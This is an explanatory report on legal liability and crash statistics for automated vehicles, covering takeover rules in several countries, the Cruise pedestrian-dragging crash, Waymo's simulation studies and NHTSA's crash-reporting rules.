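The victim does not have to wait for that decision. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must carry insurance and is liable for injuries the vehicle causes in use, even if not at fault, except in cases of force majeure. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. When an automated function causes the damage, the statute limits what the keeper and driver owe for deaths and injuries to €10 million, though Singh and Singh describe this limit as applying to manufacturers. The keeper's strict liability does not extend to a person who was operating the vehicle. German law still counts the user of a Level 3 system as the driver, so if they are hurt in the 4-second crash, they may have to prove a claim against the manufacturer. In Britain, their insurer would pay first.

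Japan also relies on someone other than the manufacturer to pay the victim. Under its Automobile Liability Security Act, whoever operates a car for their own benefit is liable for injuries unless they prove that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. A software fault therefore does not excuse the operator. The Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 3 driving since April 2020, but the driver may use a phone only if they are ready to notice at once that the system can no longer drive and to take over properly. Like the German rule, the Act does not set a takeover time in seconds.

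Florida's rule is much simpler. Section 316.85 of its statutes deems the ADS to be the vehicle's operator whenever it is engaged, unless the context requires otherwise. Read literally, the rule favours the person who ignores the demand. At 14 seconds the system is still engaged, so it is still the operator, but someone who responds at 3.5 seconds becomes the operator just before the crash. A court could use the exception for context to avoid that result. The rule concerns traffic law, so a jury would still divide responsibility for damages in all of these cases, as one did in *Benavides*.

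### Proving a software defect in the EU

Insurers and injured users who want money from a manufacturer usually have to show that the car was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes this easier for injured people. It expressly treats software as a product, which was disputed under the 1985 directive. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if the cause was within its control, such as a faulty update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

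The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

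In the 4-second crash, data showing that the car never braked for a visible truck could establish a breach of Regulation 157 and therefore a presumed defect, so the claimant would not have to find the error in the code. In the 14-second crash, the manufacturer could not reduce what it owed an injured roadworker by blaming the inattentive user, though it could seek a contribution from the user. It would owe the roadworker the whole sum, whereas Tesla had to pay only its 33 percent share of the compensatory damages in Florida. If the user were injured, a court could reduce their award for their own fault.

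The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older cars stay under the 1985 rules even if they crash years later, so most cars on the road will not benefit for some time. However, the directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as new from the time of the modification, so a company that added Level 3 driving to an older car through a software update might bring that car under the new rules.

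### What manufacturers promised to pay for

Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, though it sold no such car at the time. Mercedes-Benz said it would take responsibility while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for slow motorway traffic, was driving. It began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada.

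The ordinary meaning of that promise covers the crash at 4 seconds, because the system is still driving during the transition period. For the crash at 14 seconds, Mercedes could reply that the driver had broken their duty to respond. It could also argue that the promise covers only crashes its system caused, not every crash that happened while the system was on. A public statement like this is useful to a claimant, but it is not an insurance policy, and it doesn't set out what happens after a late takeover.

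Few people have been able to rely on such promises. Honda leased only 100 cars with its Level 3 system in Japan, starting in 2021, and has since stopped making the model. After weak demand, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it presented in January 2026 and turned to a Level 2 system. Buyers of that system have to supervise it, so they are in the same position as the drivers in *Benavides* and Riad's case.

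### How far each law settles the two crashes

The table assumes a ten-second transition period and a person who does not respond.

| Law | Crash at 4 seconds | Crash at 14 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, driving offences (once authorisation begins) | User immune | No immunity, unless the car dealt unsafely with the lack of response |
| Britain, compensation | Insurer pays | Insurer probably pays, but less to a user who was at fault |
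| Germany, keeper | Liable | Liable |
| Germany, driver | Depends on what counts as undue delay | Very probably at fault |
| Japan, operator | Liable, unless they can prove all three defences | Liable, because the driver did not take due care |
| Florida, traffic offences | ADS is the operator | ADS is still the operator, unless a court reads the rule differently |
| Florida, damages | Jury decides | Jury decides |

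The British, German and Japanese systems work well for bystanders because payment does not depend on exactly when control changed hands. Only the British Act has an express rule for someone who takes over just before impact, and that rule applies only to criminal offences. The German phrase "without undue delay" is more flexible, which helps when a severe failure leaves less than ten seconds, but drivers can't know in advance how long they have to take over.

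Courts still largely have to settle the later dispute between an insurer and a manufacturer. If the person grabbed the wheel at 3.5 seconds and steered into the next lane, the manufacturer could blame the swerve for some of the damage. The insurer would reply that the car should have begun braking three seconds earlier. To decide, a judge would need the sensor data and steering record as well as the log of who was driving.

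## What if another road user caused the crash but the automated car could have avoided it?

An automated car can obey every traffic rule and still hit someone because another road user did something dangerous. Its maker will often be right to say that the other person started the crash, but may still be partly liable if a careful driver would have avoided it, or if the car injured someone further after the first impact.

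### Starting a crash, failing to avoid it and making it worse

Researchers at Waymo call the road user who makes the first unexpected movement the initiator, and anyone who has to react to it the responder. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues stress that the initiator is not necessarily at fault. For example, a driver who turns left across oncoming traffic is the initiator, but the oncoming driver may have been speeding or looking at a phone.

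Under comparative fault, a party that carelessly fails to avoid a crash can owe a share of the damages even if it didn't start the crash. Suppose a driver runs a red light, an automated taxi with a green light hits the car, and the driver's passenger suffers $400,000 in damages. If the taxi had a clear view of the car for three seconds and never braked, a jury might put 80 percent of the fault on the driver and 20 percent on the taxi company, which would owe the passenger $80,000. If the car had come out from behind a truck half a second before impact, no driver could have stopped in time, and the company would owe nothing.

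Courts may have to consider injuries after the first impact separately. If an automated taxi could not have avoided hitting a pedestrian but then drove on with the person trapped underneath, the company could be liable for the extra injuries but not the original ones. Whoever started the crash might also be liable for a share of the extra injuries, because it is foreseeable that someone knocked down in traffic will be hurt again.

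### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and then fled.

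Cruise commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the technical causes of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---:|---|---:|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
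| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her, then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet | Up to 7.7 mph |
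| 8.8 s | It stops for good | 0 mph |

The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, so Koopman thinks the car may have broken that law. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. The car stopped tracking her reliably about a second after the Nissan hit her, and braked only because it detected an unidentified object in its lane.

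Whether a human driver would have done better depends on when the emergency began. Once the pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane, only 0.78 seconds remained before impact. Exponent found that the car could have avoided her by braking immediately, but a person who took 1.5 seconds to react would have hit her at full speed. But a driver who saw the Nissan hit her and braked firmly 1.5 seconds later would have stopped about 6 metres short of her. A more cautious driver would have slowed down earlier, when she was stranded in the next lane.

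Cruise staff said it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, calling it an "insane hypothetical". But Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved.

The dragging is much harder to defend. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began a minimal risk manoeuvre, which meant pulling over. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, before remote staff in Arizona could intervene. Its body largely blocked its laser sensors' view of the pedestrian, but her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not recognise what they were. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, and might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

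Exponent conceded that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the pedestrian survived with severe injuries, and suggests that Cruise could have made its cars wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after such a crash.

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened if not for the Nissan's driver. Koopman agrees that this is "narrowly true", but the dragging also would not have happened without Cruise's software. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the dispute would be about the car's design, as with Ford's cruise control.

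### What Cruise told regulators

Some early news reports wrongly said that the Cruise car had hit the pedestrian first. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, Quinn Emanuel found that the company's leaders became "fixated" on correcting this error and left out other important facts. The firm also found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October.

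In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but its staff did not point out the dragging. Internet problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials did see the video, and Cruise discussed the dragging with them. Journalists saw only a shorter clip that left out the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) adds that the company did not later update the media or the public.

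Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, but its first two written reports did not mention the dragging. Koopman notes that the company's deputy general counsel and communications director had approved a draft without it. Cruise included the dragging in a third report on 2 November.

Cruise emphasised the law firm Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in the 3 October briefings. The firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators, so it heard only one side's memory of those meetings. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that General Motors was also the firm's client, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

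California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, including the chief executive, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce.

By January 2024, the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating Cruise, according to Fortune (2024). The California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to pay $112,500 for withholding information. Later in 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. All three penalties were for what Cruise failed to disclose, not for how its car drove. GM gave up the driverless-taxi business in December 2024.

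### Crashes that gave the automated car no chance

On the evening of 19 January 2025, a Tesla Model Y left a freeway in San Francisco, ran red lights at nearly 90 mph and hit a line of stopped cars. SFist (2025) reports that the crash killed 27-year-old Mikhael Romanenko and his dog and injured seven other people. One of the stopped cars was an empty Waymo. According to Waymo's federal crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9724*, the empty car was waiting in the middle of three lanes when the speeding vehicle pushed another car into it from behind.

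It was the first fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driving seat, Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area, but nobody was blaming Waymo. At 90 mph a car covers 40 metres every second, and a car waiting in a queue has little room to get out of the way. The Tesla's driver told police that the car had accelerated by itself and that braking made it go faster. In September 2025 he pleaded not guilty to vehicular manslaughter, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Honolulu Man Charged with Vehicular Manslaughter*. His trial may depend on whether he pressed the wrong pedal, but Waymo would not share the fault either way.

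The crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 appears similar. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis* reported that surveillance video showed two Waymos stopped at an intersection when an oncoming SUV hit one of them at speed. Waymo said the impact pushed that car into the second Waymo and that the car also struck the vehicle behind. Three people went to hospital, including the SUV's driver, who was in critical condition, and one person from a Waymo. Wong (2026) reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that police were investigating and that their preliminary information suggested speed may have contributed.

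These Waymos had all stopped where other drivers would expect them to. A crash in Los Angeles on 26 July 2026, which began much like Cruise's, is harder to judge. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* says a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front left of a Waymo. Two of the Waymo's passengers reported injuries. Whether the Waymo could have slowed or swerved depends on how long the other car was on the wrong side of the road, which the Waymo's sensor data should show.

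### How good a driver should the car be?

Courts normally compare a driver's conduct with that of a reasonable person. Similarly, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised cars would be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers watch the road and anticipate trouble but still need time to react.

Waymo has used a more demanding comparison called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It is a mathematical model of when a sober driver who is already looking at the danger would react, and what evasive action that driver would take. No human meets this standard all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away. However, the model covers only the response to a danger. In a simulated comparison, the NIEON driver enters the conflict at the same speed and position as the automated car, so the test doesn't measure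 whether the car approached carelessly. If the Cruise crash were tested this way, the car's acceleration towards the pedestrian might not count against it.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD is closer to what a court means by a careful driver because it also simulates how a driver anticipates risks, updates beliefs about what others will do, and chooses between braking and swerving.

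The strictest test would compare the car with the best system available, so a company would be at fault whenever a competitor's car would have avoided the crash. This would give companies a strong reason to improve. But an improvement by one company could suddenly make all the others negligent, and a claimant would need access to a competitor's software to prove fault. Waymo (2022) uses a more practical comparison, with the company's own earlier software. This can show whether a new version drives worse than the last, but not whether either was good enough.

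Investigators should choose a standard before judging a crash. Koopman criticises Exponent for switching between several. In his reading, Exponent excuses the Cruise car's acceleration because a computer could confidently predict that the pedestrian would be gone, but excuses its late braking because a human could not have reacted faster.

### Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues studied whether Waymo's software would have avoided fatal crashes between human drivers, including crashes that another road user started. They identified all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and obtained records for 92. An outside engineering firm that did not know the study's purpose reconstructed how each vehicle had moved.

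The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software in a simulator. They timed its approach so that the vehicles would still collide unless the software took evasive action, and the other party never took any. They ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result. After they excluded motorcycles, heavy vehicles, roads with limits above 45 mph and some other cases, 72 crashes remained.

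| Waymo's role | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

When the software took the place of the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash, for example by stopping at red lights, giving way and staying in its lane. This is an advantage over people who drive drunk or fall asleep. But the study used only crashes that humans had started, so it could not reveal new kinds of crash that software might start.

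The responder results are more relevant to shared fault. The software avoided 82 percent of the crashes, including all ten that a pedestrian initiated. It avoided 20 of those 32 crashes without braking hard or swerving because it responded early enough, for example by slowing down gradually. It made four others less severe, reducing its impact speed by 19 to 66 percent when another vehicle turned left across its path. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind. In one, the simulated Waymo was stopped at a red light, much like the Waymo in San Francisco.

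If these results are right, "the other driver started it" would have been a poor excuse for an automated car in most of these crashes. But Waymo tested its own software in its own simulator. The reconstructions relied on police records and mostly left out other traffic, which might have blocked the car's view or its escape route. The simulator also assumed that the sensors were working normally, which they may not do in a real emergency. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that small changes could have turned some of the narrowly avoided crashes into collisions. Even if every simulation were accurate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 82 percent figure would run from about 67 to 91 percent, because there were only 39 cases.

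That comparison also used people who had crashed, some of whom may have been distracted. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared Waymo's software with the NIEON model in 16 conflicts from the same area. The software prevented 12 collisions and the model 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 84 percent for the model.

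These seem to be the 16 responder cases that remain after removing the three rear-end collisions and the 20 that Waymo avoided without urgent action. If so, an ideally attentive human who approached as Waymo did would have avoided 30 of the original 39 crashes, only two fewer than Waymo. For most of these crashes, a court would therefore reach the same verdict whether it required an attentive human's performance or Waymo's, but it would often reach a different one if it required only what the people in the original crashes managed.

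### Should the law treat software as a driver?

William Widen, a law professor, and Koopman, an engineer, want courts to judge an automated car much as they would judge a human driver. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". An injured person could then sue the manufacturer for negligence if the software drove in a way that would be negligent for a human. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, they define the standard as how an attentive, unimpaired human would drive in similar circumstances.

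The pedestrian in the Cruise crash could have argued that no careful driver would run someone over and then drive on. A jury could decide that without looking at any code, but a design-defect claim might have needed several experts, as in *Benavides*. Koopman argues in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) that product liability would still exist, but that people should not have to rely on it for everyday crashes.

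The proposal keeps the usual rules of comparative fault, so Cruise could still have asked to pay a smaller share of the damages because the pedestrian had crossed against the signal and the Nissan had hit her first. It would also let US states keep regulating driving while the federal government regulates equipment. For handbacks, the law would set a period in which a court could not blame the person taking over. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman argue that without clear limits on shared blame, the complexity of these cases could become an "overbroad liability shield".

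Some lawyers would go further and hold manufacturers liable without proof of careless driving. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety 2017* (2017) supports such strict liability for a driverless future. The association represents trial lawyers, who have an interest in making claims easier to win, but it is right that strict liability would spare victims from arguing about what a careful driver would have done. However, a claimant would still have to show that the manufacturer was responsible for the crash. The Waymo in San Francisco was involved in a fatal crash but did nothing to cause it, so a court would still need a rule to distinguish that case from Cruise's.

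Another objection is that a human standard is too low for a machine. Exponent found that Cruise's car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane, which no human could have done. If a court considered only that moment, the manufacturer would escape a negligence claim for the first impact even though its car could have prevented that impact. People may well expect more from a machine, but the proposal sets a minimum. Product liability would remain, so the claimant could still argue that slow braking was a design defect.

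Manufacturers might object that the standard is too strict. A car that crashes less often than people do may still make mistakes that no attentive person would, and paying for each one could discourage a safer technology. Koopman and Widen reply that an acceptable automated car must both lower overall risk and avoid negligent driving. Their reply is persuasive, at least for compensation. A taxi driver with 20 years of safe driving still has to pay for carelessly injuring someone, and a company whose cars crash less often should have fewer claims to pay.

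It is less clear what "similar circumstances" should mean for a car with sensors on every side. The Cruise car's camera recorded the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, but an attentive human might have been looking at the road ahead and missed it. The car should have stopped in time if the jury compares it with a human who saw everything it recorded, but the answer is less certain if that human has an ordinary field of view. A model like ReD could help, but the best-known models come from Waymo, which would be a defendant in some of these cases. Waymo has released ReD's research code under a non-commercial licence for uses such as research and teaching, which may not cover a claimant's paid expert witness.

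## How do crash counts treat these cases?

The empty Waymo waiting in traffic in San Francisco in January 2025 did nothing to cause the crash that killed Mikhael Romanenko. It still appears in federal data as an automated vehicle in a fatal crash, because US companies have to report such crashes whoever caused them. The reports help investigators find problems, but their raw total is a poor measure of how well the software drives.

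### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order applied to 106 companies in May 2026. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the version in force. A company must file a report if it learns of a crash on a US public road, its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash was over, and the result meets one of these thresholds:

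| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | Report the following month, but only if the automated vehicle struck something or crashed alone | No report |

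Suppose a Tesla Model Y scrapes a parked van, causing $3,000 of damage and no injuries. Tesla has to report the crash if the car is a robotaxi running an ADS, but not if it is an identical car running FSD under a customer's supervision. Partly for this reason, NHTSA expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year and only 3,700 for Level 2 systems, although millions of cars have Level 2 systems.

The order defines its terms broadly. An automated car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed. So if an ADS brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a third car, the company may have to report that collision. A system also counts as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on and it did not turn on. The airbag deployment, injury or towing that makes a crash reportable can involve any vehicle in the crash.

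A company must file a report as soon as it receives an allegation that meets the criteria, even if the source is a news story or customer complaint it has not checked, so a report is not an admission of fault. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wants to hear of crashes while the evidence is fresh, and that waiting for verification would cause delay. It calls the reporting order an early-warning mechanism and says it did not design the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

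Some crashes also have several entries, because companies file updates and two companies may hold different information about the same crash. NHTSA publishes an identifier for matching these entries, but it can be missing or wrong. Counting the rows will probably give too high a total number of crashes.

The agency looks for patterns in what the cars did. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into the automated-car developer Avride after identifying 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety driver on board. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the cars had moved into the paths of other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Avride said that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen. That may well be true, but a falling rate does not excuse a recurring error.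 The company recalled 223 vehicles in August.

### What changed in June 2025

Before June 2025, companies had to report every ADS crash, however slight. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) describes the changes, which reduced the paperwork considerably. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. In most cases only one company has to report each crash, and companies no longer file a monthly report when they have had no crashes. For Level 2 systems, NHTSA no longer requires reports of crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing.

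The $1,000 reporting threshold is the change that matters most for crashes in which a self-driving car is hit from behind. If a driver bumps a stopped robotaxi and does $600 of damage, the company usually has nothing to report. NHTSA wanted to filter out many such crashes because it had found that "fender benders" seldom helped its investigations.

But the rule applies whether or not the automated car was stationary. If an ADS brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind taps its bumper, the rule excludes that crash too, although it could be an early sign of phantom braking. NHTSA accepts that automated cars can contribute to crashes in which they are struck, but relies on more severe crashes, complaints and news reports to reveal such problems. A crash that sends a motorcyclist to hospital must still be reported, however little damage it does, so the rule mostly excludes early evidence of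 a problem, from before anyone is badly hurt.

The changes also make it risky to compare totals from before and after June 2025, because a company's reported crashes could fall sharply without any change in its cars or the drivers around them. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests consumer products, called the reporting programme vital but objected that the new version exempted some crashes and did little about companies that underreport.

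The order was still in force at the end of 2026. It runs for three years from April 2025, but NHTSA also needs the White House budget office to approve the paperwork. The last approval, from March 2023, covered three years, so the agency applied in 2026 to reinstate it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential. Another commenter wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems altogether. The agency replied that reports on those systems had informed numerous investigations, and it kept the order unchanged.

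NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The law firm Honigman reported that, under an earlier version of the plan, NHTSA would have considered requiring companies to disclose their fleet sizes and mileage. These figures would be the most useful addition for calculating crash rates. But in May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the current order, saying this would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies.

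### Does Autopilot switch off so that crashes don't count?

The federal count includes crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the system switches off just before it. Some of Tesla's critics suspect that Autopilot switches itself off at the last moment so that Tesla can leave the crash out of its statistics. NHTSA did find that in 16 crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average.

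Tesla uses a shorter window in its own safety statistics. It counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before the crash. The table shows how each window treats a crash that is otherwise serious enough to count.

| When the system stopped driving | Federal window (30 seconds) | Tesla's window (5 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 second before impact | Counted | Counted |
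| 1.65 seconds before, as in Key Largo | Counted | Counted |
| 10 seconds before | Counted | Not counted |
| 40 seconds before | Not counted | Not counted |

Tesla's own figures would therefore also include a crash in which the system switched off at the last second, if the company applies its rule as stated. However, of the 55 accidental steering overrides that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 led to a crash within five seconds, so Tesla's five-second window could miss up to 12, or 22 percent. Five seconds is also half the time that UN Regulation 157 normally gives a driver to respond to a transition demand.

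NHTSA says it uses a 30-second window to allow for the time a handoff takes and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. This is sensible for finding defects, but it can distort a crash rate. Suppose a driver switches off Autopilot at a highway exit and hits a car on a side street 20 seconds later. The crash counts as an Autopilot crash, even though the last 20 seconds of driving count as manual miles. Over many trips, the long window adds crashes to the automated total without adding the miles that go with them. Tesla's shorter window creates a smaller bias of the same kind.

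There is much less evidence about motive. NHTSA reported when Autopilot stopped controlling the cars, but not that Tesla had designed it to stop to hide crashes. Automatic emergency braking or a driver's last-moment input could explain many of the cases. A company that left out reportable crashes would also risk a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

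A late switch-off could still help Tesla's public image. The statement "Autopilot was not on at impact" may be true but mislead anyone who does not know that Autopilot was on two seconds earlier. This is a good reason to ask when the system stopped driving, but it is not evidence that Tesla planned the switch-off to protect its image.

### Forty crashes and four crash rates

Even a complete and accurate list of crashes can produce very different rates. Suppose a fleet of automated cars, some with safety drivers, has 40 crashes in 10 million miles:

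- In 22, another vehicle runs into the back of a stopped car.
- In 4, another vehicle runs into the back of a car that has just braked hard.
- In 6, another vehicle hits the car in some other way, such as from the side.
- In 5, the automated car strikes something.
- In 3, a person has taken over shortly before the crash.

| Crashes included | Number | Rate per million miles |
|---|---:|---:|
| All crashes | 40 | 4.0 |
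| Only those in which the automated car struck something | 5 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus those after hard braking | 9 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus those after a takeover | 12 | 1.2 |

The company could advertise 0.5 and a critic could publish 4.0, and both would be telling the truth. The higher figure shows how often these cars are in any crash, but most of those crashes reveal little about the software. The lower figure leaves out any crash that the software caused by braking for no reason.

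The rate of 1.2 is a reasonable first estimate of how often the software may have contributed, but whoever calculates it should also look at the individual crashes. If three of the four hard-braking cars had stopped for pedestrians, those three crashes should be removed from the count. If any of the six cars that another vehicle hit from the side could have avoided the collision by slowing down earlier, those crashes should be added.

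Human drivers' crashes must be filtered the same way. Suppose human drivers have 60 crashes over the same distance on the same roads, and strike something in 15 of them. Counting all crashes, the automated fleet's rate is 33 percent lower (4.0 against 6.0). Counting only crashes in which the vehicle struck something, it is 67 percent lower (0.5 against 1.5). But if the company compares its 0.5 with the human 6.0, its cars appear to crash 92 percent less often. That figure greatly overstates the difference because it excludes crashes in which other people hit the automated cars but includes those in which other people hit the human drivers.

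Researchers can fairly easily sort human drivers' crashes by which vehicle hit the other, because police reports usually describe this. Sorting them by hard braking is much harder, since few human drivers leave a record of how hard they braked and why. Takeovers have no human equivalent. For a fair comparison, it will often be best to count every crash above a given severity for both self-driving cars and human drivers.

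Filtering also leaves fewer crashes, which makes the rate more uncertain. With 40 crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fleet's rate runs from about 2.9 to 5.4. With five, it runs from about 0.16 to 1.17, so the highest plausible rate is about seven times the lowest.

The federal reporting rules would change the total again. If 12 of the 22 crashes with a stopped car did less than $1,000 of damage and hurt nobody, the company would have reported all 40 crashes under the rules in force before June 2025 but only 28 under the later rules. Its reported crash rate would fall by 30 percent, to 2.8, even though its cars drove the same way.

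### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts all crashes of a given severity, regardless of who was at fault, and does the same for human drivers. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo's cars and about 58 for human drivers. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, a reduction of 357, which implies about 78 crashes for its cars and about 435 for human drivers.

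Waymo (2026) also estimates that its cars have prevented 841 injury crashes. It puts the reduction at 93 percent for injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 percent for those involving cyclists and 82 percent for those involving motorcyclists.

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which a Waymo was standing still and could not avoid being hit. The human benchmark includes such crashes too, so it is hard to attribute the results to filtering that favours Waymo. Counting crashes that no driver could prevent probably makes the difference between a careful driver and an average one look smaller.

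Outsiders can check Waymo's count by looking up the federal report for each crash and sorting the crashes themselves. According to Waymo (2025), its downloadable files give each crash's federal report identifier and combine reports from before and after the June 2025 changes.

The rule changes could affect Waymo's count of crashes with any injury, its broadest category. For example, Waymo no longer has to report a crash in which a driver bumps one of its cars, does $600 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck that needs no hospital treatment. The effect is probably small, since light contacts rarely injure anyone, and it cannot explain the reductions in serious injuries or airbag deployments.

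A larger limitation is that the results can't be assumed to hold on rural roads or fast freeways. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance, and an earlier edition of the figures, from Waymo, used human benchmarks for surface streets. It is also too early to compare deaths alone with much confidence. US roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at the national average 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths.

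Researchers can also compare automated and human drivers by counting liability claims, which are demands that one party pay for harm to another. Quartz reports that the research on Waymo's safety includes a collaboration with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. A driver who runs into the back of a stationary taxi has little basis for a claim, so the 22 crashes with a stopped car in the example above would produce few claims against the fleet. Human drivers' insurers would also receive few claims for crashes in which someone else hit their customers. Counting claims therefore filters out roughly the same kinds of crashes for both groups, without a researcher having to judge each one.

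The filter is imperfect because people can claim, and companies can settle, without any finding of fault. General Motors, for example, settled with the motorcyclist whom San Francisco police had blamed for his own crash. Some people may be quicker to claim against a large technology company than against a neighbour, which would make automated cars look worse. Claims can also take months or years to arrive, so a study that ends too soon after the driving it covers will undercount them. Waymo took part in the work, so it is not an independent check on the company, unlike the insurance institute's study by Teoh and colleagues.

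### Tesla's figures and its blacked-out reports

Tesla's published figures are harder to interpret because FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, whose record depends on both the software and the driver. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, the company promotes FSD as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. But if the driver brakes just before FSD would have hit a cyclist, no crash is recorded and the miles still count in Tesla's favour. Waymo's figures come from cars with nobody in the driving seat to correct a mistake, so the two companies' results are not comparable even when their percentages are similar.

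Motorhead compares Tesla's claim with the federal reports. In the first nine months of 2026, Teslas using driver assistance had 536 highway crashes in which an airbag deployed, up 160 percent from a year earlier, and 414 on other roads, up 186 percent. The total rose from about 350 to 950. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than the miles people drove with the software.

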